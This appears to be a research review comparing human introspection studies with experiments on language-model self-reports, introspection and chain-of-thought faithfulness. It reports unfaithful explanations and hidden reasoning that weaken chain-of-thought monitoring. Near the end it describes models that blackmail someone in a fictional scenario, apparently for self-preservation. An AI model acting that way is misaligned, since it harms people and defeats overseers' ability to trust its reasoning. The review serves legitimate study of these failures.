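Researchers were turning reports into working rules long before this experiment. Bettman (1970), in *Information Processing Models of Consumer Behavior*, modelled two shoppers' grocery choices as decision nets, which are branching series of questions that end in buying or rejecting a product. According to Reisen and colleagues, the models were based on what shoppers said while thinking aloud in the store. Their predictions of the shoppers' actual choices were highly accurate. In 1979, Hillel Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz also built a model from think-aloud transcripts, and it too predicted decisions well.

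Larcker and Lessig (1983), in *An Examination of the Linear and Retrospective Process Tracing Approaches*, asked 31 people whether they would buy each of 45 stocks, based on six facts about each stock. The participants then explained their procedure and, with a researcher's help, drew it as a diagram. These diagrams reproduced 84.4 per cent of the decisions, compared with 73 per cent for linear models, which add up the six facts with fitted weights. This is a tougher comparison than the one with standard rules for choosing phones, because each person had a separately fitted linear model.

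The 84.4 per cent for stocks is not directly comparable with the 73 per cent for phones, because guessing would be right half the time for stocks and a quarter of the time for phones. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, the results are about 0.69 for stocks and 0.64 for phones. The 0.69 may still overstate how well the stock diagrams predict choices, because if someone turned down 80 per cent of the stocks, a rule that always answered "don't buy" would be right 80 per cent of the time.

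Predicting choices that a person has already made is also easier than predicting new ones. Reisen and colleagues note that "postdiction" is the correct word for what their rules did. A stronger test uses held-out cases, which play no part in writing or choosing the rule. Xie and colleagues took a step in this direction by scoring their programs, some of them based on think-aloud transcripts, on choices they had not shown the language model.

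However, those scores also determined which program the language model would try to improve next, and which of the ten runs the researchers kept. Selecting programs this way inflates their scores. If ten programs each guessed at random on ten choices between two gambles, the best would get about 7.4 right on average. The programs written without the spoken reasoning had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two groups is more trustworthy than either group's score. An unbiased estimate of accuracy would need choices that weren't used in the selection.

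A good test of a person's reported strategy would start by writing it as a procedure that someone else could follow, including cut-offs and tie-breaking rules. The person should confirm that the procedure is what they meant before seeing any test cases. This matters especially when a language model turns the report into a program, because the program may contain steps the person never mentioned.

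The test should then use cases on which rival rules disagree, as they do on the original phone table. An outsider who has seen the same earlier choices should also write a rule, and both rules should be tested on the same new cases. Repeating some cases would show how much of the error comes from the person's own inconsistency.

A rule can pass all these tests and still be wrong about the steps, because different procedures can lead to the same choices. The search trace can rule out the reported procedure if the buyer never opened a cell the procedure requires and had no other way of knowing the score in it.

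The same test would be easier to run on a language model. A researcher could ask the model for its rule, give it hundreds of new tables, and repeat each table with no memory of the earlier answer. If the model always gives the same answer to the same table, inconsistency cannot explain any of the wrong predictions made from its stated rule.

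## Reported weights compared with weights fitted from choices

Learning someone's complete decision procedure takes a long interview. Asking how much each attribute mattered to them is much quicker, and a researcher can estimate the same weights from their choices.

### Estimating weights from choices

For choices between two options, researchers usually fit the weights with logistic regression. It assumes that people add up weighted scores but do not always choose the option with the higher total. The probability of choosing A over B is

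1 / (1 + e^(−V)), where V = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each d is A's score on one attribute minus B's score, and each w is the weight of that attribute. In the original phone table, A scores 5 points higher than B on camera, 4 higher on battery and 2 lower on price. With the table's weights, V is 1.3, so the predicted probability that the buyer chooses A is about 79 per cent. A computer adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the choices as well as possible.

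Doubling every weight makes the predicted choices more consistent without changing the attributes' relative importance. The size of the fitted weights therefore depends partly on how consistent the person was, so researchers usually look at the correlation between reported and fitted weights instead. This correlation can be high even when the report contains large errors. Suppose a buyer considers only price, out of nine attributes, but reports that four others counted half as much as price. The reported weights still have a correlation of 0.71 with the true weights, even though four of the reported influences are false.

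Psychologists made such comparisons in the 1970s and 1980s, and many concluded that people have poor insight into their own weights. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes the older results as mixed and criticises the method. Most of the studies used small groups of students, whose choices had no real consequences. More seriously, the researchers assumed everyone adds up weighted values, so they could mistake an accurate report of a shortcut for an error.

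Suppose a buyer uses take-the-best and truthfully says that the camera comes second, after price. If no two phones in the test cost the same, the camera never decides a choice, and its fitted weight will be close to zero. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the buyer had exaggerated the camera's importance, because the regression measures only what influenced this particular set of choices.

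### Homes to rent and films to watch

Morris and colleagues therefore estimated each person's method as well as their weights. They allowed for three shortcuts:

- using only one attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all
- noting which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much

People can combine some of these shortcuts, giving six possible methods, including weighted adding. Weighted adding was the best fit for only 40 per cent of participants, so the older assumption would have been wrong for most of them.

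Three studies each had about 240 participants after exclusions. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, such as size and traffic noise for homes, or plot and dialogue for films. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers asked them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not warn them that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered and read a description of each shortcut before saying whether they had used it. In the film study, they also had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen.

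| Measure | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for the three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Participants who described the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

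About half of the participants in the studies of homes used only one attribute, compared with 15 per cent in the film study. These participants could get a nearly perfect correlation just by naming that attribute, but the correlations remained high without them. The correlations also stayed fairly high for the three heaviest attributes, so people were not scoring well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored.

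People were less accurate about their method. Random guessing would be right one time in six, and participants were right at least twice that often, but in every study more than half got some part of their method wrong. So people who accurately report what mattered to them may still misreport how they combined those factors.

The questions came after the choices, so they could not have changed them, but the instruction to pay attention might have. People watching how they choose may settle on a simple rule that is easy to remember. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that 100 low-stakes choices with many attributes may also have encouraged simple strategies. They point out that most everyday choices don't come in tables, and that people may find it harder to tell what influenced them when nobody has listed the attributes.

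The results still surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes, and their average prediction was a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three of them. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. The experts may not have expected so many people to choose by a single attribute, but their prediction was also far below the 0.75 and 0.82 found for people who did not choose that way. Their prediction that 36 per cent of people would correctly describe their own method was almost exactly right.

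Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Participants' choice method, how well the statistical model fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions together explained at most about a quarter of the variation. Morris and colleagues also tried reasoning tests, attention tests and questionnaires about how much self-insight people feel they have, but none of these reliably predicted accuracy.

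Some of this variation is probably noise, because a correlation based on nine attributes is an imprecise score for one person. Nobody took the test twice, so it is unclear how much of the difference between people would appear again on a second test. Noise also makes it harder to find anything that predicts accuracy. Still, these results give no reason to put more trust in the accounts of people who feel they know themselves well.

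### What an outsider could work out

Nisbett and Wilson's observers had only a one-line description of each fact about the job applicant. Morris and colleagues instead showed each observer all 100 choices made by one participant, then asked the observer to estimate that person's weights and method. Each study had about 210 observers. The researchers paid the observers for accuracy but had not paid the original participants for it, which should have favoured the observers.

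The participants still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Participants were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to describe the whole method correctly. That implies that observers did so roughly 26 to 38 per cent of the time, so one in six was too low a standard because observers can learn quite a lot from someone's choices.

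This is good evidence that people know more about their choices than other people can easily infer, but weaker evidence that they have direct access to the decision process. The participants outperformed observers who judged 100 choices by eye. An observer who ran the same regression would have matched the fitted weights exactly, because those weights come entirely from the choices the observers saw.

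Participants may also have relied on private knowledge. Someone who has always hated small homes could report a heavy weight on size without recalling any of their choices. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Observers who resembled the participant in age, race and similar characteristics did no better than other observers, and participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. But neither check can rule out beliefs peculiar to one person. The researchers suggest adding a planted cause, such as a subtle visual cue that changes how people choose in a way they would not expect, and then testing whether they can report the change.

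A study of food choices found far less agreement. In an undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) gave 471 people 27 choices between foods that varied on nine nutritional and sensory attributes, and also had them rank the attributes. The attribute they ranked first mattered most in their choices only 12.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 11.1 per cent expected from random matching. Farber concluded that people had limited awareness of how they chose food.

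The low number of choices is a more likely explanation for much of this. Simulations by Morris and colleagues indicated that they needed about 100 choices to measure nine weights and a decision method accurately. Farber had three choices per attribute, and could not classify 53.8 per cent of participants as using any systematic strategy. The near-chance result is suspicious, because even a stranger who assumed that most people care about taste should do better than chance. People may really know less about how they choose food, but finding out would take a longer test.

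### Random preferences in language models

Fine-tuning, which continues a language model's training on new examples, lets an experimenter give the model a random taste in homes and then ask it to describe that taste, which is not possible with a person. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators.

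Each kind of choice involved five attributes, with weights drawn at random from −100 to +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 choices for each character but not the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression on those choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice and report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without saying which option they preferred. The models therefore could not work out the weights by looking back at their choices.

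| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and weights fitted from the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and fitted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports by the original model and the same fitted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported and fitted weights after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models learned the preferences well and could report them with moderate accuracy, although nobody had trained them to report preferences. The original models, which had not seen the characters' choices, did little or no better than chance, so general knowledge about what buyers want cannot explain the result.

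For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The training did not include the characters in the test, so the models could not simply repeat reports from it. They must have learned something about how to report weights in general.

The researchers also tested native preferences, which the fine-tuning had not covered, such as which cereal the model would choose for Jean Valjean. The correlation between reported and fitted weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o after training on reports, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation here, because a model might choose the cereal most people would expect Valjean to like and then report the weights most people would expect, without any information about how it chose.

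The models could already use common sense before the training, so common sense alone cannot explain the improvement. But they may have learned how to fill in the answer, for example by using negative numbers for features that a character dislikes. Researchers could test this by training another copy on reports in the same format but with shuffled weights. If that copy also improved, the training would have taught it to use the scale better rather than to report its own preferences.

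Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' accuracy with the 0.80 found for people choosing homes. The two figures are not quite equivalent, because the human figure averages each person's separate correlation, while the model figure pools 500 weights from 100 characters. When Morris and colleagues analysed all their participants together, the standardised slopes relating reported to fitted weights were 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52. The trained models are probably in the human range by either measure, although they had five attributes to report and people had nine.

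### Access or a learned self-description

A model's reports could be accurate because one stored preference affects both what it chooses for Macbeth and what it says about him. Fine-tuning could instead have separately taught the model to choose condos with high ceilings for Macbeth and to describe him as someone who likes them. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call the second case causal bypassing, meaning that training produces a correct report that isn't caused by the state it describes.

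If later training made Macbeth prefer low ceilings, a report drawn from the preference itself would change too, while a separate description might not. Likewise, a person who once cared most about price may keep saying so for years after starting to choose phones by their cameras. Morris and Plunkett argue that stored self-knowledge is also likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot cover them all.

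Plunkett and colleagues do not claim to have ruled this out, and say they are agnostic about whether the models were introspecting. Their experiment also lacks a strong observer control, because the original models had never seen the characters' choices. That makes them more like Nisbett and Wilson's observers than observers who had studied 100 choices. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from the same examples and ended up with similar weights, so each model's reports would probably describe the other's choices almost as well as its own. The experiment therefore can't show that either model has special knowledge of itself.

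*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the design with the Qwen3 family, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The study needed only 16 test choices per character, partly because it could record the probability the model gave each option, which is more informative than the choice alone.

Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well before it could report its preferences. Early in training, its fitted weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the random ones but only 0.25 with its own reports. Later, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was trained only on choices. Two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also learned to choose well, but their reports were negatively correlated with their choices. The researchers have no explanation for this. A model that chooses well may therefore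 still report its preferences poorly, even if it was trained in the same way as one that reports them well.

They also looked inside the network for a common cause of choices and reports. For 32 new characters, they trained a small add-on to the early version and another to the later version. They estimated how much each part of each add-on contributed to choices and to reports. If the same parts matter for both, the reports may draw on the preferences behind the choices. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

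A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the accuracy of its reports seemed to depend on which layers held the preferences. In the accurate reporters, the parts that mattered most for both choices and reports were around layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate reporters, the parts that mattered most for choices were at layer 49, perhaps too late for the process that produces reports to use the information. In a 14-billion-parameter model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers produced much better reports than also training later layers.

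This is better evidence of access than accuracy alone, but it is not conclusive. All the accurate reporters were built on the later version and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so other effects of longer training could have caused the difference in similarity. The scores of the two groups also overlap, so the test cannot establish whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model with accurate reports but low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true for the wrong reason.

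Reactivity may be a problem for models too. In *Don't Ask* (2026), researchers changed affective states inside models and found that the models' numerical ratings of those states changed as expected. But the rating question also altered the states, so the ratings didn't reliably measure the states as they were before the question. Plunkett and colleagues asked for weights without letting the model state a choice, and nobody knows whether the model processes such a question the same way it processes a choice.

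### When another model does the explaining

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues developed the usual observer control for models, in which one model is trained to predict its own behaviour and another is trained on the same data to predict the first one's behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, the first model's predictions were more accurate. The overview also describes a study in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The overview calls the overall evidence mixed.

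An advantage in predicting its own behaviour does not show that a model knows the reasons for it. Someone who wants to know which phone they would buy can imagine the choice and see what they pick without learning why. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do something similar by computing its answer internally and then reporting the feature it was asked about. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also accepts that models have this advantage, but he attributes it to their access to their own learned concepts and does not think it demonstrates explicit awareness of how they process information.

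Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested knowledge of what happens inside the network. They trained two models as explainers of themselves and each other. In one task, they replaced some of a model's activations while it completed a sentence. For example, a model completing "Paris is the capital of" might receive activations from a sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be. In another task, the explainer predicted what would happen to the answer to a multiple-choice question if the researchers removed a hint.

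| Task | Model being explained | Correct when explained by itself | Correct when explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Replaced activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Removed hint | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2% | 33.1% |

In the activation task, each model explained itself better than the other model did. In the hint task, however, Qwen explained Llama better than Llama did. Li and colleagues still see a self-advantage, because each explainer did better on itself than on the other model. That comparison is hard to interpret because Llama did so poorly on the task. Its score for explaining itself fell slightly after training, from 21.0 to 18.2 per cent.

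A third task suggests that the advantage may depend on being similar to the model being explained, rather than on being the same model. Explainers had to describe which kinds of text produced a given pattern in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. On patterns from ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7, and Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, scored 49.3. Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6, which rose to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a component to translate the smaller model's activations into a form more like the larger model's own. All the explainers received the same activations, so the lower-scoring models seem to have had more difficulty reading the information, rather than less information to read.

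Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage in a study of unexpected responses to ordinary requests. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model misstated which numbers a short computer program could produce. After the researchers renamed "max" and "min" in the program to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on data about itself and data about the other, to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. For both models, the other model predicted these changes as well as the model itself did.

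These results conflict less than they seem to. Models had the clearest advantage over unrelated models in the two tasks that involved reading their own activations. An outsider can often guess the effects of hints and edits from the text, which it can read as well as the model can. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, a more capable model that saw only the conversation did about as well as the models trained to predict themselves.

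An outsider may not even need to be a language model. In one kind of experiment, researchers label sentences according to a model's activations and test whether the model can learn the labels from examples. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that simple classifiers learned the labels at least as well as the model did, using only the initial numerical codes for the words, before the model had processed them. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the most common label. The models' earlier success therefore did not require access to their internal states.

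### A stricter definition of introspection

Some of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each fragment of text. A model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

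In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition would also count someone as introspecting when they learn they have a fever by reading a thermometer. They propose that a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. A model that guesses its sampling temperature from its own sentence about elephants would not meet this standard, because anyone can read the sentence and make the same guess.

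Researchers asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2, then to judge whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature behind their own sentences and those of other models. They did no better than chance, and were no more accurate about their own sentences than about other models' sentences.

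The experiments show that a model can sometimes satisfy the lightweight definition without reliably knowing its settings. They reveal less about whether models know their own preferences, because a model has no direct access to its temperature, whereas the preferences that Plunkett and colleagues instilled are part of the network.

Meeting the stricter definition would not rule out causal bypassing either. A stored description of Macbeth's preferences could meet it, as long as no outsider could learn those preferences as reliably with the same effort. Morris and Plunkett would not count that as introspection, because the report would not depend on the preference. Testing Song and colleagues' definition would require a different comparison, between the model's reports and an outsider's estimates made with the same effort. Plunkett and colleagues asked for each set of weights ten times, so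 the outsider could estimate the weights from ten of the model's choices. If the model's reports were more accurate than those estimates, they would be useful in practice whatever their source.

### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations help an observer, which is another language model, predict its answers. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. The observer then predicts the model's answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation reveals how the model decides, the prediction made with it should be more accurate.

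The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the most that was possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, they gain 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6 per cent. The researchers estimated that inconsistent answers limited its score to 77.8 per cent, so most of the shortfall from 100 per cent had some other cause.

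Depending on the model, between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight ahead, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

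For their observer control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with own explanations | Score with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were more useful in every family, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the advantage is small, at roughly one extra correct prediction in a hundred. An unrelated model could also provide the information behind about nine-tenths of the explanations' benefit.

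The outsiders were also at a disadvantage because they had explained their own answers without seeing any of the model's other answers. By contrast, Morris and colleagues' human observers saw 100 choices, and Karvonen and colleagues' outsiders trained on the same data as the models they were predicting. An outsider that had studied a few hundred of GPT-5.2's earlier answers might have noticed that it treated men and women differently, and could then have given a more useful explanation than GPT-5.2 did.

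## Whether a chain of thought is a think-aloud report

Researchers often describe a chain of thought as a model thinking out loud. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it at least analogous to human thinking out loud, because in both cases the steps put into words feed back into the reasoning. Ericsson and Simon defend think-aloud reports under conditions that language models meet only in part: people voice thoughts that are already in words in short-term memory, do not stop to explain themselves, and would have taken the same steps in silence.

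### The text as working memory

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each fragment of text through a fixed series of layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that while a model works on a new fragment, each layer can draw on what lower layers computed for earlier fragments. A result from the top layers can return to the bottom for further calculation only if the model writes it down. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to pass through the text.

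A person multiplying 17 by 45 can hold the intermediate product 315 in mind without saying it. A model that cannot do the whole calculation in one pass has to write 315 in order to use it. The model's text is therefore the closest thing it has to short-term memory, whereas a person's transcript is a copy of what was in memory. The text also lasts longer than human short-term memory, because a model can usually reread everything it has written.

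Activations also carry information from one fragment to the next, but not in words. A model can do part of its reasoning in them without writing it down, much as people stop voicing the steps of a skill they have practised. Korbak and colleagues accept this, and argue only that sufficiently hard tasks force some of the reasoning into the text, and that people can normally understand that text because models learned to write from human language. The first claim follows from the design of the transformer. The second depends on a habit that further training could change, and a model could in principle use ordinary words to mean something else.

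On easier tasks, a model may write down its steps only out of habit. Researchers are also experimenting with models that reason at length in their activations, and such models might not need to write their reasoning down.

### Training in place of a listener

Ericsson and Simon warned that people who think aloud tend to slip into explaining themselves to a listener. For a model, the nearest equivalent is the pressure from training to look helpful and harmless. When a user asks an ordinary chatbot to reason step by step, that pressure applies to the reasoning as much as to any other output.

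Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, can be closer to the think-aloud ideal. If training rewards only correct final answers, the reasoning has to help the model reach them but does not have to look good. Social pressure may therefore affect it less than it affects what a student tells an experimenter.

Training can bring this pressure back, however. Developers may reward reasoning that is shorter or contains nothing offensive. Even if they reward only the answers, training a model to give pleasing answers may also change the reasoning it writes, because the same network writes both. In the 1989 experiment on gambles, having a listener probably changed how people calculated. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could instead change the text without changing the underlying process.

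Readers may not see the raw chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI's reasoning models provided summaries instead, and some of Anthropic's models showed no reasoning by default. A summary is written after the chain of thought and could easily leave out the hesitations and false starts that make a think-aloud transcript informative.

### Why removing the text may remove the reasoning

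The usual test for reactivity compares people who think aloud with people who work in silence, and it assumes that the silent group still reasons. A model that writes nothing may be unable to do the same reasoning, so a difference in accuracy does not show that the text is a distorted record. Taking away someone's pencil and paper would be a similarly poor way to find out whether their written long division shows how they got the answer.

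In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They also edited the model's reasoning, a test with no close human counterpart. An experimenter can swap a photograph after someone has chosen it, but can't replace a thought halfway through a decision and let the person continue from there.

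In one test, the researchers cut the model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model carry on. One question said that 30 per cent of a population owned a television and that 24 per cent of those owned at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2 per cent of the population owned at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, it calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent.

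| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answer changed after cutting | Answer changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The last two columns are averages over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake. The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra, but it could answer school science questions without any, and the text made almost no difference there. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much the model relies on its reasoning. On the logic questions, reasoning raised the score by only a point, yet cutting it changed about a quarter of the answers, so it must have turned some right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers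 into right ones.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the model merely benefited from more processing before it answered. The dots did not improve accuracy. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the exact wording did not carry hidden information. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the written reasoning, probably because those models could do more without it.

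These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the model's reasoning averaged four sentences and nobody had trained it to reason at length. But later work supports the finding that writing can hurt as well as help. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes tasks, such as recognising faces and learning an artificial grammar, on which verbal reasoning lowers the performance of both people and models. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models' accuracy tends to rise and then fall as their reasoning gets longer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) checked what models would answer at successive points in their reasoning, and found that they could reach the right answer and then abandon it.

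### Rerunning the reasoning from one sentence

Cutting a chain of thought short can miss the importance of a sentence whose effect comes later. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, give the example of a model asked how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was going to answer 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal first. That led to the correct answer, which is 19 because the first of the 20 digits is a zero. A model forced to answer straight after that sentence has not done the conversion yet, so the sentence seems to have had no effect.

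Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. They used ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they ran the model 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that the model could write something else. They ignored replacements that meant much the same as the original, then compared the final answers using

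D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the share of runs that end in a given answer without the sentence, and q is the share with it. If 30 of 100 runs reach 19 without the sentence and 80 do with it, and all the others reach 20, D is about 0.58. If the sentence makes no difference, D is zero.

Sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier idea had the largest effects. Calculations, which had seemed most important when the researchers forced early answers, mattered less. This makes sense because once the chain of thought includes a plan to convert a number to decimal, the model will probably do the same arithmetic even if someone deletes a line of it. The evidence comes mainly from one model and ten problems. The problems were chosen because the model's answers to them varied, since a problem it always solves would leave almost nothing to measure.

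### Unused steps and repaired steps

Suppose a model compares the three phones by weighted adding and writes that phone A scores 7.5. A researcher changes the score to 5.5, which is below C's 6.4, but the model still recommends A. It may have settled on A without using the total, or it may have used the total, noticed the error and recalculated it. The answer is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model relied on its written reasoning.

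This ambiguity affects *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026), an experiment on an agent built on GPT-4o. Khanzadeh reversed the first step of the agent's reasoning, had the agent rewrite the remaining steps, and used another model to judge whether the final answer had changed. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92 per cent of general knowledge cases, 96 per cent of science cases and 20 per cent of mathematics cases. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans are not causing climate change, yet it gave almost the same answer about global warming as before. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "Reasoning Theater" and concludes that the model's existing knowledge determines the answer.

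The contrast with mathematics fits the results from 2023, but the conclusion goes too far. Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often spotted the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual view. In those cases the later text may have influenced the agent's final view. The numbers are also uncertain. The description of the experiment mentions 500 queries, while the discussion refers to 30 reasoning traces. The reported rates of 92, 96 and 20 per cent cannot all come from 30 traces, because they would need at least 40 in total.

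Some repairs to a chain of thought are easy to see. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine openly available models in seven ways, such as inserting false facts, random characters or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models usually recovered, often after expressing doubt. When a passage about slavery appeared in the middle of an algebra problem, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and went back to the algebra.

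Paraphrasing did more consistent damage than any other edit, even though it kept the meaning. It removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Seven of the nine then wrote 22 to 62 per cent less. Lanham and colleagues had found that wording hardly mattered, but it evidently does for models that check themselves by writing "wait".

Models make other corrections without writing them down. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning. On school mathematics problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 carried the mistake through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the correct answer in 55 to 78 per cent of cases. In one case, the reasoning concluded that the answer was $20, but the model answered $18. The models corrected the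 mistake in writing less than 6 per cent of the time.

Phan and colleagues infer that the models detect the error internally. The models might instead have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again, so the researchers also hid the question. The pattern persisted, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the reasoning may contain enough of the question for the models to solve it. Either way, the chain of thought left out whatever produced the answer.

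Without edits, such silent recoveries occurred in less than 2 per cent of all runs, but most runs contained no error to recover from. On the school problems, the smallest DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5 per cent of its runs and still answered correctly in 1.9 per cent of all those runs, so it recovered from about one wrong conclusion in nine. That rate is still far below the rate for inserted mistakes. A model's own errors probably occur on problems that are hard for it, whereas an experimenter can insert errors into problems that are easy for it. Recovery from inserted mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on its own steps.

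In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with visible repair by removing an idea again whenever it came back. They counted the removals needed to eliminate it, then measured the effect on the outcome. They tested four models in a fictional scenario where models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four removals, and losing them hardly affected whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

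Anyone who took the stated motive as the cause could therefore be misled. But even after the experiment removed sentences about self-preservation, a tendency toward it might still have influenced the model through its activations.

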